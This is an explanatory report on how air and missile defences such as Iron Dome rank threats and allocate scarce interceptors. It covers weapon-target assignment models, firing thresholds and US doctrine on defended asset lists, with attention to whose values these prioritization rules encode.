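# How Air and Missile Defences Choose Which Threats to Intercept, and Whose Values the Choice Follows

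## How an air-defence system decides what to shoot at

Air defence means finding attacking aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and destroying them before they arrive. Engineers have automated parts of it since the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the Mark 56, the first automatic air-defence system. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) counted at least 89 countries that had automatic air-defence systems. The principle has hardly changed. A radar finds and follows objects, and a computer ranks them and directs the weapons.

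An interceptor is a missile fired to destroy an incoming missile, rocket, drone or aircraft. Interceptors are expensive and slow to make. By April 2026 the United States had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors in its war with Iran, at over $4 million each, according to Defense Department estimates reported in Ynet's *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*. A defence that cannot shoot at everything needs a prioritization rule, meaning the thresholds, weights and lists a system uses to rank threats and decide which to leave alone. People write that rule, mostly well before an attack, and so decide whose homes, bases or power stations are defended when there are too few interceptors.

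Israel's Iron Dome, in service against short-range rockets since 2011, illustrates the steps well because its designers built it to ignore rockets that will do no harm. A battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### From detection to a predicted impact point

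The radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echoes. When successive echoes fit a single moving object, the computer opens a track, which is the system's running record of that object's position, speed and assigned identity. All the later steps rely on the track, so any errors in it carry over into them.

The system next classifies the object by type, mainly from its speed and trajectory. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships at close range, is about the simplest example. According to SIPRI, its control computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two preset limits, which operators can adjust. Those limits reflect a judgement about mistakes as well as engineering, because a wider speed band takes in more weapons and more things that are not weapons. Firing at something that is not a threat,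 such as a friendly or civilian aircraft, is a false engagement. A leak is a real threat that gets through because the defence did not detect it, misjudged it, left it alone or failed to hit it. For a given radar and a given amount of time, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse, and the answer can depend on where the gun is. Phalanx at sea can also fire at fast boats, while its land version, Centurion, engages only projectiles in the air, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

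With aircraft, crews must also work out whether the target is friendly. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer. A correct answer establishes that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder or an airliner without the military code will also be silent. Crews reduce the uncertainty by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and marking zones where it is safe to fire. They still need a rule for a silent aircraft that appears where none is expected. A bad rule can lead to fratricide, the military term for attacking one's own or allied forces by mistake. Crews of the Patriot missile system did this in 2003, and Hawley (2017) writes from long experience with that system.

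For a rocket the decisive calculation is where it will land. Once its motor burns out, an unguided rocket follows a path that gravity and air resistance fix, so a computer with a good estimate of its position and velocity can run the path forward to the ground. Errors grow along the way. If the estimated speed is off by one metre per second and the rocket has 40 seconds left to fly, the predicted impact moves by something like 40 metres; with 10 seconds left, by about 10. The forecast is therefore an area. An Israeli officer responsible for warnings described it as an ellipse that shrinks the longer the missile flies, in a press report from the 2014 Gaza war, *An Iron Dome launcher in Ashdod firing an interceptor*. The military laid that ellipse over a map of 235 warning zones and sounded sirens only in the zones it touched. (A drone or a cruise missile can turn, so its present course is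 a much poorer guide to where it will end up.)

Suppose a rocket's predicted impact ellipse mostly covers fields, but the rocket has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the edge of a town. If a battery fires at every such rocket, it uses about ten interceptors for each one that would have hit the town. Holding fire saves those interceptors but lets that rocket hit the town. Radar engineering cannot determine which policy to choose, and public accounts of Iron Dome do not give its threshold for firing.

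Waiting for a smaller ellipse helps only up to a point, because it leaves less time to shoot. Natan Barak, head of the company that wrote Iron Dome's control software, said in the same press report that at the shortest ranges there is less than a second to launch. He called the Tel Aviv area easier to defend than Sderot, a town beside Gaza, because greater distance allows greater precision. Distance alone therefore gives residents of the two places unequal protection, even before anyone decides which place has priority.

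### Ranking the threats and assigning interceptors

Threat evaluation means estimating whether a track is hostile, what it will hit and how much harm it would do. Iron Dome's software compares a rocket's predicted impact area with a map of defended assets, which are the places, forces or facilities that the defence has been told to protect. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the system "is not configured to fire on rockets headed toward unprotected areas". *Lessons from the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013) reports that 875 of the 1,506 rockets fired at Israel during the eight days of fighting in November 2012 fell on open ground, and that the batteries did not fire at them.

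An air-defence system's choice of targets depends heavily on its map, which reflects people's decisions. According to the radar maker's account in DefenceTalk's *IAI Touts Performance of Iron Dome Radar*, Iron Dome does not launch an interceptor if it has "defined" the impact area as uninhabited. Somebody chose how many houses make a place inhabited, how old the survey may be, and whether a factory or a road junction counts. The categories can also change by the hour. The 2014 press report says that Iron Dome defended school buildings only while they were in use, which cut the number of launches.

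In an interview with Ynet, the retired Israeli brigadier general Eran Ortal distinguishes two ways of choosing which threats to intercept. Selective interception means engaging a threat only if it is predicted to land in an area marked for protection. Discriminatory interception means giving a threat priority because of the type of weapon it is, such as a nuclear missile or a missile with several warheads, wherever it may land. A defence can use both at once. Ortal says that Israel draws its protected areas narrowly, while the United States has traditionally applied a much broader standard. He suspects that shrinking stocks have pushed American commanders towards stricter criteria. This is plausible, and if he is right, the same power station in the Gulf could be worth an interceptor one month and not the next because stocks had fallen.

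When several threats arrive together, the system must rank them. Close-range guns generally engage the most imminent threat first, while more elaborate designs compute a score. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm (2009)* combines indices for each threat's intent and capability with its proximity to defended assets. It then assigns threats to assets using a version of the "stable marriage" procedure, which matches two groups by their preferences. Each threat goes to the asset with which it has the highest weighted score, or to the next asset on its list if the first already has as many threats as its defences can handle. The software can then look for a weapon able to stop the threat in time.

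This scheme judges "intent" by geometry, so an aircraft that is heading for an asset and will reach it soon scores high, whatever its pilot has in mind. An airliner descending towards an airport next to an air base would therefore get a fairly high score. The index is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. The weights are proxies too. A companion design, *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation (2009)*, lets users try different weights in offline scenarios to find the optimal ones. Whoever decides how many points to deduct for a lost runway and for a lost apartment block largely determines which weights are optimal.

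Weapon assignment means deciding which interceptors, if any, to fire at which tracks. Barak described software that builds hundreds of possible interception plans for a single rocket and picks the best. Deciding how many interceptors to use is harder. Crews sometimes fire two at one target, which raises the chance of stopping it but leaves one fewer for the next. Holding some back protects people who have not yet been attacked, but increases the risk to people under a rocket already in the air. The size of the reserve depends on how long commanders expect the fighting to last and how much risk they will accept now to reduce the risk later.

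### Firing and checking the result

Some air-defence systems fire only after a person approves, which is called having a human in the loop, while others fire by themselves unless a supervisor stops them, which is called having a human on the loop. Phalanx belongs to the second group and can shoot without human permission or input, according to Defense One (2025). Israel's Arrow system, which intercepts ballistic missiles launched from as far away as Yemen or Iran, gives its crew more time, and a single officer decides when to press the button, according to Ynet's *'There are nights we'll never forget'*.

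Published accounts conflict over whether soldiers or software decide what Iron Dome intercepts. IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, a profile of soldiers on the Israeli military's website, credits them with deciding in under seven seconds whether to intercept. Mosaic's *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) reports that an automated system makes the whole decision against the shortest-range fire, and that the five soldiers in the control trailer have no time to push a button. The 2014 press report describes an operator who presses "confirm" and software that then picks the moment of launch. All three could be true of different ranges or different years. SIPRI says that for systems of this kind the mode of operation depends on the threat and the circumstances. Neither the military's profile nor Mosaic's account is conclusive, because the profile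 is publicity for the soldiers and a system that needs no operator reflects well on its inventors.

A soldier's power to veto a launch may matter less than it seems. With seven seconds to decide, the soldier can stop a launch if, say, a friendly aircraft is nearby, but cannot reconsider whether a village belongs on the map of defended areas. The soldier is also prone to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's recommendation more than its reliability warrants. The people who drew the map and set the thresholds made most of the decision earlier.

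An interception can also endanger people, because fragments of both missiles fall to the ground. Army Technology's *Iron Dome* says that the system detonates the rocket over a neutral area. The 2014 press report, which draws on interviews with the developers, describes an exception. When an interception is possible only above a populated area, the operators still prefer it to letting the rocket land, because falling debris does less damage than a live warhead. This surely reduces the total harm in most cases, but it also moves some of the danger from people at the predicted impact point to people the rocket would have passed over.

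After the attempted intercept, the crew checks the radar. If the track continues on its course, the interceptor missed. The crew may be able to fire again if they have time and interceptors left, but otherwise the threat gets through.

### What it means for a prioritization rule to be aligned

Researchers in artificial intelligence use "alignment" to mean the fit between what a system does and what people want from it. In air defence, a prioritization rule is aligned if it does what the ministers, commanders and officers with authority over it would endorse on reflection. This means they would endorse it knowing its consequences, including which places it leaves out and how often it errs in each direction.

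A rule can work as written and still be misaligned with what the officers who wrote it care about. Suppose the software uses a school's timetable to decide whether the building needs defending, and families from houses without shelters start sleeping there. The timetable still lists the school as empty at night, so the software follows its instruction and lets a rocket fall on it. The officers are horrified, because they cared about the people in the building and used the timetable only as a proxy for whether anyone was there.

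An aligned rule can still be unfair, and the people it affects may not accept it. A government might study a map that leaves out a hamlet, understand what that means for the residents, and keep the map. The rule would then be aligned, but the residents could still reject it, perhaps with excellent reasons. Bedouin villagers in Israel's Negev desert went to court over their own lack of protection.

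It is also not always obvious who the responsible people are. When the first Iron Dome battery arrived, the Israeli military concluded that it would do the most good guarding bases and other strategic sites, which Shapir considers the most reasonable choice on operational grounds. Residents of the towns under rocket fire protested, and politicians ordered the military to defend the towns. Where ministers command generals, the ministers' view decides, but a software engineer who takes requirements only from the air force could easily write a rule that follows the generals' view instead.

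### The kinds of evidence

Militaries keep the rules for choosing targets secret. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, gathered public information on 28 systems, not including Iron Dome. They warned that many capabilities are not public, that descriptions of automation are vague and at times contradictory, and that outsiders cannot be certain of the rules of engagement, the orders that tell crews when they may fire. Outsiders must therefore learn most of what they can about the values these systems follow from indirect evidence.

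Mathematical models show which allocation follows from a given set of weights, but not where the weights should come from. Published doctrine records what commanders tell planners to protect, though a battery under attack may do something else. Officials must give reasons in court cases, but only for decisions about places that somebody sued over. Accident investigators can question crews and reconstruct a decision second by second, but they study failures, so their reports provide little evidence of how often the same arrangement worked.

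Wartime counts cover thousands of rockets but come mostly from the defending side, which also decides what to count. CSIS notes that the 90 per cent success rate Israeli officials gave for May 2021 covers only rockets selected for interception. It therefore leaves out any rocket that the software wrongly predicted would land on open ground. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time, such as how often the machine's advice is wrong, but the volunteers know that no lives depend on their decisions.

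## Mathematical models of interceptor allocation

In operations research, the mathematics of using scarce resources well, choosing which missiles to shoot at is called the weapon-target assignment problem. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the economist Alan Manne. The "weapons" are the defender's interceptors, and the "targets" are the incoming missiles.

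A mathematical model of interceptor allocation takes numbers for how much each thing matters and works out which interceptors to fire at which threats. It also needs an objective, the quantity that the best plan minimises or maximises. Most of the literature uses one of two objectives.

### Valuing missiles or valuing places

Manne's version gives each incoming missile a value and looks for the plan that lets the least value through. This is the target-based objective:

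minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ sⱼ

The letter j numbers the missiles, and Σⱼ means the sum over all of them. Vⱼ is the value that planners put on stopping missile j, and sⱼ is the probability that it survives the defence. Suppose the crew fires xⱼ identical interceptors at missile j, and each has a probability p of destroying it, called the kill probability. The missile survives only if all of them miss, so sⱼ = (1 − p)^xⱼ. If p is 0.8, the missile has a 0.2 chance of surviving one interceptor and a 0.04 chance of surviving two. The crew cannot fire more interceptors in total than it has.

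The asset-based objective puts the values on the places under attack. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, write it in essentially this form:

maximise Σₖ Wₖ × Πⱼ (1 − dⱼ sⱼ)

Here Wₖ is the value of defended asset k, and Πⱼ multiplies together the terms for all the missiles heading for that asset. The probability that missile j destroys the asset if it gets through is dⱼ, so 1 − dⱼsⱼ is the chance that the asset survives that missile. The product is the probability that it survives them all, assuming that the outcomes are independent. A software fault that makes every interceptor miss would break that assumption, and the formula would then overstate the benefit of firing several interceptors at once.

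The asset-based objective needs more information, because the crew must know where each missile is going. Hosein and Athans say that when this is unknown, the best the defence can do is target the most dangerous missiles.

### Two towns and two interceptors

Suppose two missiles are heading for town A and one for town B, and any hit destroys a town. The defence has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and time to fire only once. Its commander values B at 60.

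The crew must stop both missiles aimed at A to save it, because either one would destroy the town. If the crew fires one interceptor at each of them, A survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B is lost. If it fires both interceptors at the missile aimed at B, B survives with probability 0.96, for an expected value of 57.6, and A is lost. If it uses one interceptor to defend each town, the expected value saved is 48, all of it in B.

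Defending A is therefore the best plan only if 0.64 times A's value is more than 57.6, so A must be worth more than 90. If the commander raises A's value from 89 to 91, all the interceptors move from B to A. A must be worth more than 1.5 times as much as B to get any protection, only because the enemy sent two missiles at it.

Now suppose that the commander values A at 70 but the software uses a target-based rule, which assigns each missile the value of the town it threatens. The table gives the value each plan saves and the score the rule gives it, which is the value of the missiles the plan is expected to destroy.

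| Plan | Chance A survives | Chance B survives | Expected value saved | Target-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each of A's missiles | 0.64 | 0 | 44.8 | 112 |
| One at a missile heading for A, one at B's | 0 | 0.80 | 48 | 104 |
| Both at B's missile | 0 | 0.96 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

The target-based rule defends A and saves 44.8 when it could have saved 57.6. It ranks the three plans in reverse order because it counts A twice, once for each missile, although the town can be destroyed only once. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule fails to choose the best plan whenever A's value is between 12 and 90.

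The same rule would be right if damage added up. If A's two missiles were heading for separate districts, each worth 70, and a hit on one left the other standing, stopping either missile would save 70 whatever happened to the other, and 112 would be the correct figure for what the first plan saves. If the districts were instead worth 35 each, so that A as a whole was still worth 70, the best plan would be to use one interceptor for B and one for either district. This would save 76 on average, compared with 57.6 for using both on B and 56 for using both on A.

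So with A weighted at 70 and B at 60 in both cases, the commander should give B both interceptors if one hit destroys a whole town, but split them if one hit destroys half of A. The assumption about damage matters as much as the weights, but it looks like a technical detail, and ministers are much less likely to discuss it when they talk about priorities. Adding up the damage from each hit is probably a fair approximation for small rockets falling on a large city, but it is a poor one for a power station with a single control room or for a nuclear warhead.

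### Computing the best plan

Anyone can compare the plans for two interceptors by hand, but there are about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 interceptors to 20 missiles. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the target-based problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with size. As Hosein and Athans point out, the target-based problem is a special case of the asset-based one, so the asset-based problem must be at least as hard.

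For years engineers took the problem's NP-completeness as a reason to settle for heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually find a good plan without proving that it is the best. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs design for the American missile shield that President Reagan had proposed, uses them for this reason. Twenty years later *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that existing exact methods could not handle even 20 interceptors and 20 missiles, and introduced one that could handle 80 of each.

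The difficulty has since largely gone away for the standard problem. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved cases with 10,000 interceptors and 10,000 missiles on a laptop. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so a clever program can still be quick on the cases that people actually give it.

Their program treats each possible group of interceptors for one missile as a pattern. It starts with a few patterns and finds the best combination of them. From that solution it calculates a value for each interceptor, roughly how much the total would improve if there were one more like it, and uses these values to search for a new pattern worth adding. When no such pattern remains, the solution may still assign fractions of interceptors, such as half of one to each of two missiles. If so, the program splits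 the problem into cases that rule the fraction out, and continues. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, used this method to match 400 interceptors to 400 missiles in under a second on a desktop computer.

Those benchmark problems use the target-based objective. If the same solver were given the two towns, with A at 70 and each missile valued at its town's worth, it would almost instantly find the plan that scores 112, and B would be destroyed needlessly. Faster solvers have made the choice of objective more important, because slow computation is now rarely a good reason for accepting a bad plan.

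In the two-town example of the asset-based problem, the first interceptor assigned to A brings no benefit, and the second brings all of it. A program that assigns interceptors one at a time, each to wherever it helps most, might therefore never start defending A. Hosein and Athans avoid this by grouping the interceptors needed for each place and comparing the average gain per interceptor. Their method does not always find the best plan, but it gives an upper limit on how far its plan can be from the best.

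### Preferential defence

Preferential defence means leaving some places undefended to defend others properly. It can be the best plan even when all the places are equally valuable.

Hosein and Athans's *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* gives an example with ten assets, each worth 1 and each attacked by ten missiles. The defence has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and a missile that gets through destroys its asset with probability 0.8. Their method assigns 30 interceptors to each of six assets, 20 to a seventh, and none to the other three. On average, 5.30 assets survive. If the defence gave every asset 20 interceptors, an average of 4.74 would survive, by the formula above.

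The three abandoned assets have the same weight as the rest, and every choice of three scores the same on the objective, so somebody has to choose them by some other means. One option is a lottery. Before the draw, each asset would have a 53 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 47 per cent under equal shares. If the assets were towns, their residents might therefore all prefer the lottery in advance. After the draw, though, three towns would learn that nobody was going to defend them, and I doubt any government would want to announce that.

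The gain from abandoning places can also be very small. In their 1990 paper, Hosein and Athans vary the number of missiles aimed at each of ten equal assets, always allowing two interceptors per missile. Each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, and any missile that gets through destroys its asset. The best plan they find defends all ten assets when 12 missiles attack each one, but abandons three when the number rises to 13. By the formula, that plan saves 5.99 assets on average, compared with 5.88 if all ten get equal shares. A computer that picks the higher number will leave three assets undefended to save about 0.1 more on average. That difference is smaller than the error in most estimates of kill probability, and a sensible designer would have the software report near-ties like this one to a person.

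Spreading interceptors evenly is the best policy when all the missiles are alike and the aim is to stop as many as possible. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves this for identical interceptors fired in a single salvo. Each extra interceptor assigned to a missile adds less to the chance of stopping it than the one before. So if one missile has at least two more interceptors than another, moving one across always lowers the expected number of missiles that get through. With 21 interceptors, ten missiles and a kill probability of 0.8, an even spread misses 3.7 per cent of the missiles on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for random assignment.

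Washburn (2000) had already stated the conclusion of Hong's theorem in *Notes on Firing Theory*. The same allocation also results from adding interceptors one at a time where each helps most, a method that other researchers proved optimal in 1959. The theorem is compatible with preferential defence because Hong counts missiles, whereas Hosein and Athans count the places that survive. Their best plans divide interceptors unevenly between places, but evenly among the missiles aimed at the same place when kill probabilities and lethality are the same for all of those missiles.

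### Firing again after seeing the result

All these plans commit every interceptor at once. In the alternative, which researchers call "shoot-look-shoot", the defender fires again only at whatever survives the first shots. If each interceptor independently has a 0.8 probability of stopping a missile, firing two together stops it with probability 0.96. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same probability but uses 1.2 interceptors on average.

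Checking the result of one shot before firing the next can also change which town the crew should defend. In the two-town example, a crew with time for two rounds can fire at one of A's missiles first. If it hits, the crew fires at A's other missile. If it misses, A can no longer be saved, and the remaining interceptor goes to B, where its expected value is 0.8 × 60 = 48. The plan is worth 0.64 times A's value plus 9.6 (0.2 × 48). Concentrating on B is still worth 57.6, so the two plans are equal when A is worth 75, compared with 90 when there is time for only one round. A commander who values A at 80 should therefore defend B if there is time for one round and start with A if there is time for two. The extra round lowers B's chance of survival from 96 to 16 per cent, with no change in the value placed on either town.

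The best sequence is hard to work out because each decision depends on results that are not yet known. As a shortcut, Pytlak and colleagues' program plans the whole remaining engagement, carries out only the first part of the plan, observes which missiles survive, and then plans again.

A simpler rule may be enough for a crew. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round at threats that may differ in how hard they are to destroy. It considers three objectives: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible on threats that other interceptors have already destroyed. If all the threats are equally hard to destroy, or if the defence can fire only one or two interceptors a round, spreading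 fire evenly over the surviving threats is optimal for all three. This rule is useful because a crew can follow it without knowing how hard each threat is to destroy.

It can fail when threats differ. In one of the paper's examples, a single interceptor misses the three threats with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the crew has three interceptors a round for three rounds. In the best first round, the crew fires two interceptors at the hardest threat, one at the next hardest and none at the easiest, which can wait for a later round. Starting with the hardest threat is not always best, however. In another example, the crew faces four threats with miss probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and has three interceptors a round for two rounds. It does best to fire one interceptor at each of the three easier threats in the first round and none at the hardest.

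Chen and colleagues also prove that if the number of interceptors per round keeps pace with the number of threats, and no threat is almost impossible or almost certain to hit, then spreading interceptors evenly clears the attack at most a fixed number of rounds later than the best policy, though that number is not necessarily small. The guarantee is much weaker when there is only one round and some threats are much harder to hit than others. For ten threats, it can be as low as 2.5 per cent of the best achievable chance of stopping them all.

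The paper uses "fair allocation" to mean spreading interceptors evenly across the incoming missiles. Its model has no towns and assigns no values to what a missile might hit. The objective rewards only clearing every threat, which is reasonable for a lone ship that one hit could sink. In the single-round example with two towns, this objective gives every plan a score of zero because two interceptors cannot stop three missiles, so it does not favour a plan that saves people over one that saves no one. The model also gives the crew new interceptors each round and requires them to fire them all, so it does not address whether to keep some back.

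### Two thresholds for firing at all

The basic assignment problem likewise assumes that the defence uses everything it has. As Pytlak and colleagues remark, "No one fires everything they have for economic reasons." A crew also has to decide whether a track is worth an interceptor. Two simple calculations show what that decision depends on.

Take an aircraft that may or may not be hostile. Let h be the probability that it is, L the loss if a hostile aircraft gets through, and F the loss if a false engagement destroys a harmless one. An interceptor destroys whatever the crew fires it at with probability p. Firing prevents an expected loss of h × p × L and causes an expected loss of (1 − h) × p × F. Ignoring the cost of the interceptor, the crew should fire if the loss prevented is larger. The p cancels, which leaves

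h > F / (F + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. If destroying an airliner is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the crew should fire only when it is at least 90 per cent sure the aircraft is hostile. By the same formula, a standing order to fire at anything with at least a 20 per cent chance of being hostile implies that letting an attacker through is four times as bad as firing on a harmless aircraft, even if the officer who wrote the order never made the comparison.

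Silence in reply to an IFF query shows how much this matters. Suppose that one in 100 aircraft on a certain approach is hostile, that hostile aircraft never answer correctly, and that 5 per cent of the others fail to answer too. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 100 are hostile and silent, while 495 are harmless and silent. A silent aircraft is therefore hostile with a probability of about 17 per cent. Firing on silence alone makes sense only if a leak is about five times as bad as a false engagement. (The calculation assumes that the crew must decide now. If it can wait for better evidence, the threshold should be higher.)

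The other calculation concerns a threat that is certainly hostile but may not do much harm, at a time when stocks are low. Let H be the expected harm if nobody engages it: the chance that it hits something multiplied by the damage if it does. Firing one interceptor prevents p × H. Keeping the interceptor has a benefit only if the defence would otherwise run out. Let r be the probability that the defence will later be one interceptor short, and H′ the expected harm from the threat that would then go unopposed. Keeping the interceptor prevents p × r × H′ on average, so the crew should fire if

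H > r × H′

If a hit counts as 100, the rocket with a one-in-ten chance of hitting the edge of a town has an H of 10. If the threat that would go unopposed later is a rocket certain to hit a similar town, H′ is 100, and the crew should fire as long as r, the chance of running short, is below 0.1. With a resupply due tomorrow, r might be 0.02, and the crew should fire. In the fourth week of a war, r might be 0.3, and the crew should let the same rocket fall, even though nobody has decided that the town matters less. This is one way shrinking stocks could produce the stricter American criteria that Ortal suspects.

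A second interceptor for the same threat helps only if the first one misses, so firing it is justified only if H is more than r × H′ / (1 − p), which is five times the ordinary threshold when p is 0.8. To account for an interceptor's price, c, a government can add c / p to the ordinary threshold. It must then express c in the same units as H, which means putting a monetary value on harm. Many officials would rather not do this, but they do it implicitly whenever they limit how many interceptors to buy.

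### Attacks of unknown size and the Prim-Read rule

The quantities r and H′ are forecasts about the rest of the war. Washburn examines what a defence can do with little or no forecast when attackers approach a single site one after another. If the defender knows how many attackers are coming, firing the same number of interceptors at each gives the site its best chance. If the number is unknown, it may be better to fire more at the early attackers, because later ones may never come.

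One approach is to maximise the average number of attackers needed to destroy the site. In Washburn's example, each attacker destroys the site with probability 0.8 if it is not intercepted, and the defence has 11 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.5. The best schedule fires three interceptors at each of the first two attackers, two at each of the next two, and one at the fifth, leaving none for later attackers. Destroying the site then takes 4.27 attackers on average, compared with 1.25 if it had no defence.

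The Prim-Read rule, first proposed for defending sites against intercontinental missiles, limits how much the enemy can gain per missile. The defender picks a ceiling and assigns interceptors to successive missiles so that the probability of losing the site, divided by the number of missiles fired, never exceeds the ceiling, however many the enemy fires. With the same kill probabilities and a ceiling of 0.3, the chance of losing the site must be at most 0.3 against one missile, 0.6 against two and 0.9 against three. Washburn meets each limit in turn with the fewest interceptors possible, assigning two to the first missile and one each to the second and third. Four or more missiles need no further interceptors, since no probability can exceed 1. Extending his calculation to 11 interceptors lowers the ceiling to about 0.145, with a schedule of 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the first six missiles.

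*Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) extends the rule to a whole country with too few interceptors for all its cities and factories. Planners assign interceptors to sites in advance and cannot move them during the attack. Karr argues that only the more valuable sites should get interceptors, and that each defended site should remain a more attractive target than any undefended one. Otherwise the enemy would attack the undefended sites instead, and the interceptors would be wasted. The defended cities are meant to use up the enemy's missiles. People in the undefended places are protected only if the enemy runs out of missiles before attacking them.

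The Prim-Read rule assumes that the attacker can find out the defender's firing schedule. Washburn thinks the rule is probably a mistake when that assumption is false, because it treats identical sites equally when the best course may be to abandon half of them and defend the others strongly.

But preferential defence depends on forecasts too. *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size* (Bracken, Falk and Tai, 1986) models 1,000 equally valuable sites and 3,000 interceptors that never miss. A defender who expects 6,000 missiles does best to leave half the sites undefended. If only 1,000 missiles come, and the attacker knows what the defender assumed but not which sites have interceptors, half the sites are lost, even though there are three interceptors for every missile. Had the defender planned for 1,000 missiles, about 86 per cent would have survived. Planning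 for the larger attack therefore means losing many more sites in the smaller one, and somebody has to decide which to plan for.

### Where the values come from

In all these models the values are inputs, so if somebody swaps the numbers for A and B, the solver still works but defends the other town. Militaries have their own procedures for ranking what they defend, but a ranking often contains too little information for these formulas. If planners say only that A comes before B, the commander still can't decide how to allocate two interceptors, because the answer depends on whether A is worth more than one and a half times as much as B.

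An outsider also cannot easily infer a battery's values from its behaviour. Someone who sees a battery defend B, and knows every other detail of the example, learns only that its rule assigns A a value below 90. If the kill probability is really 0.6, the crossing point moves to 140, so the designers could value A more than twice as much as B and the battery would still defend B. A battery that uses the target-based rule could defend A with any value above 60. Unlike a language model asked to assign interceptors, an optimisation model has its asset weights written down somewhere, so the surest way to learn them is to ask for the file that contains them.

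Some values are built into the objective rather than the weights. Both formulas use averages, so if A is worth exactly 90, a 64 per cent chance of saving A and a 96 per cent chance of saving B score the same, 57.6. A cautious commander might much prefer the near-certainty of saving B, and so might a commander who thinks B has already been abandoned too often. Adjusting the value of A to express either preference in this attack would distort the decision in the next, where the number of missiles will be different, so the designers would have to change the formula.

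## Military doctrine on what to defend

In the American armed forces, the values used in allocation models begin as rankings on two lists. The critical asset list ranks the places, forces and facilities that a commander thinks should be defended. The defended asset list is shorter and contains those that will be. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) explains how officers get from the first list to the second, and warns that there will usually be more assets needing defence than means to defend them.

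The 2017 edition has been replaced by a newer one, dated April 2023 in the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Reading the new edition online requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*. The U.S. Army (2020) gives more detail in its field manual on air and missile defence, but that manual also has a successor, from August 2025. Zhang and Yu's *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* found significant changes in the new manual's operational concepts. Today's procedures may therefore differ in detail from the 2017 and 2020 texts.

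Doctrine is a good guide to who has the authority to decide and which criteria they should use, but not to the decisions themselves, because the military keeps the lists secret and does not publish the software settings that implement them. Even the procedures are only partly public, since ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) has appendices available only on a classified network.

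### From critical assets to defended assets

The joint force commander is the officer in charge of all the American forces in an operation. This commander's planning staff draws up the critical asset list from nominations by the land, sea and air forces, with a separate list for each phase of the campaign. The staff scores each asset on three criteria:

- Criticality is how essential the asset is to accomplishing the mission.
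- Vulnerability is how easily an enemy could find, hit and damage the asset, and how long it would take to repair or replace.
- Threat is the probability that a capable enemy will watch or attack it.

Once the joint commander has approved this list, it goes to the area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across the region. That officer works out how much the available launchers, radars and fighters can protect, and proposes a defended asset list for the joint commander to approve. The area air defence commander then uses the lists to assign units such as Patriot batteries, according to the U.S. Air Force. A board reviews the defended list during the campaign, and the joint commander must approve any changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect changes when a new phase begins, when launchers are lost or arrive, and when interceptors run low.

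The scoring process, which the Joint Chiefs call "objective", makes the staff ask the same questions about every asset, but the weights given to the answers depend on the commander's intent and plan. In an invented example, a staff scores four assets out of ten on each criterion and adds up the scores.

| Asset | Criticality | Vulnerability | Threat | Total with equal weights | Total with criticality doubled |
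|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| Airbase | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Power station | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 26 |
| Town | 2 | 8 | 9 | 19 | 21 |

If there are enough launchers for two assets, the power station and the airbase are on the defended list when the criteria have equal weights. If the weight on criticality is doubled, the port moves from last place onto the list and replaces the power station, even though the estimates of how likely the enemy is to attack the power station and how badly it would be damaged have not changed.

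The town ranks below the top two with both sets of weights. It would reach the top two only if criticality counted for less than five-sixths as much as each of the other criteria. It ranks low mainly because of its criticality score of 2, which assumes that the mission is to win a military campaign. If the mission were to keep the inhabitants alive, the staff might give the town a 9, and it would then come first with either set of weights. The argument over Israel's first Iron Dome battery was partly a disagreement about the mission. The generals who wanted to guard bases and the politicians who wanted to guard towns could have used the same definition of criticality and still disagreed.

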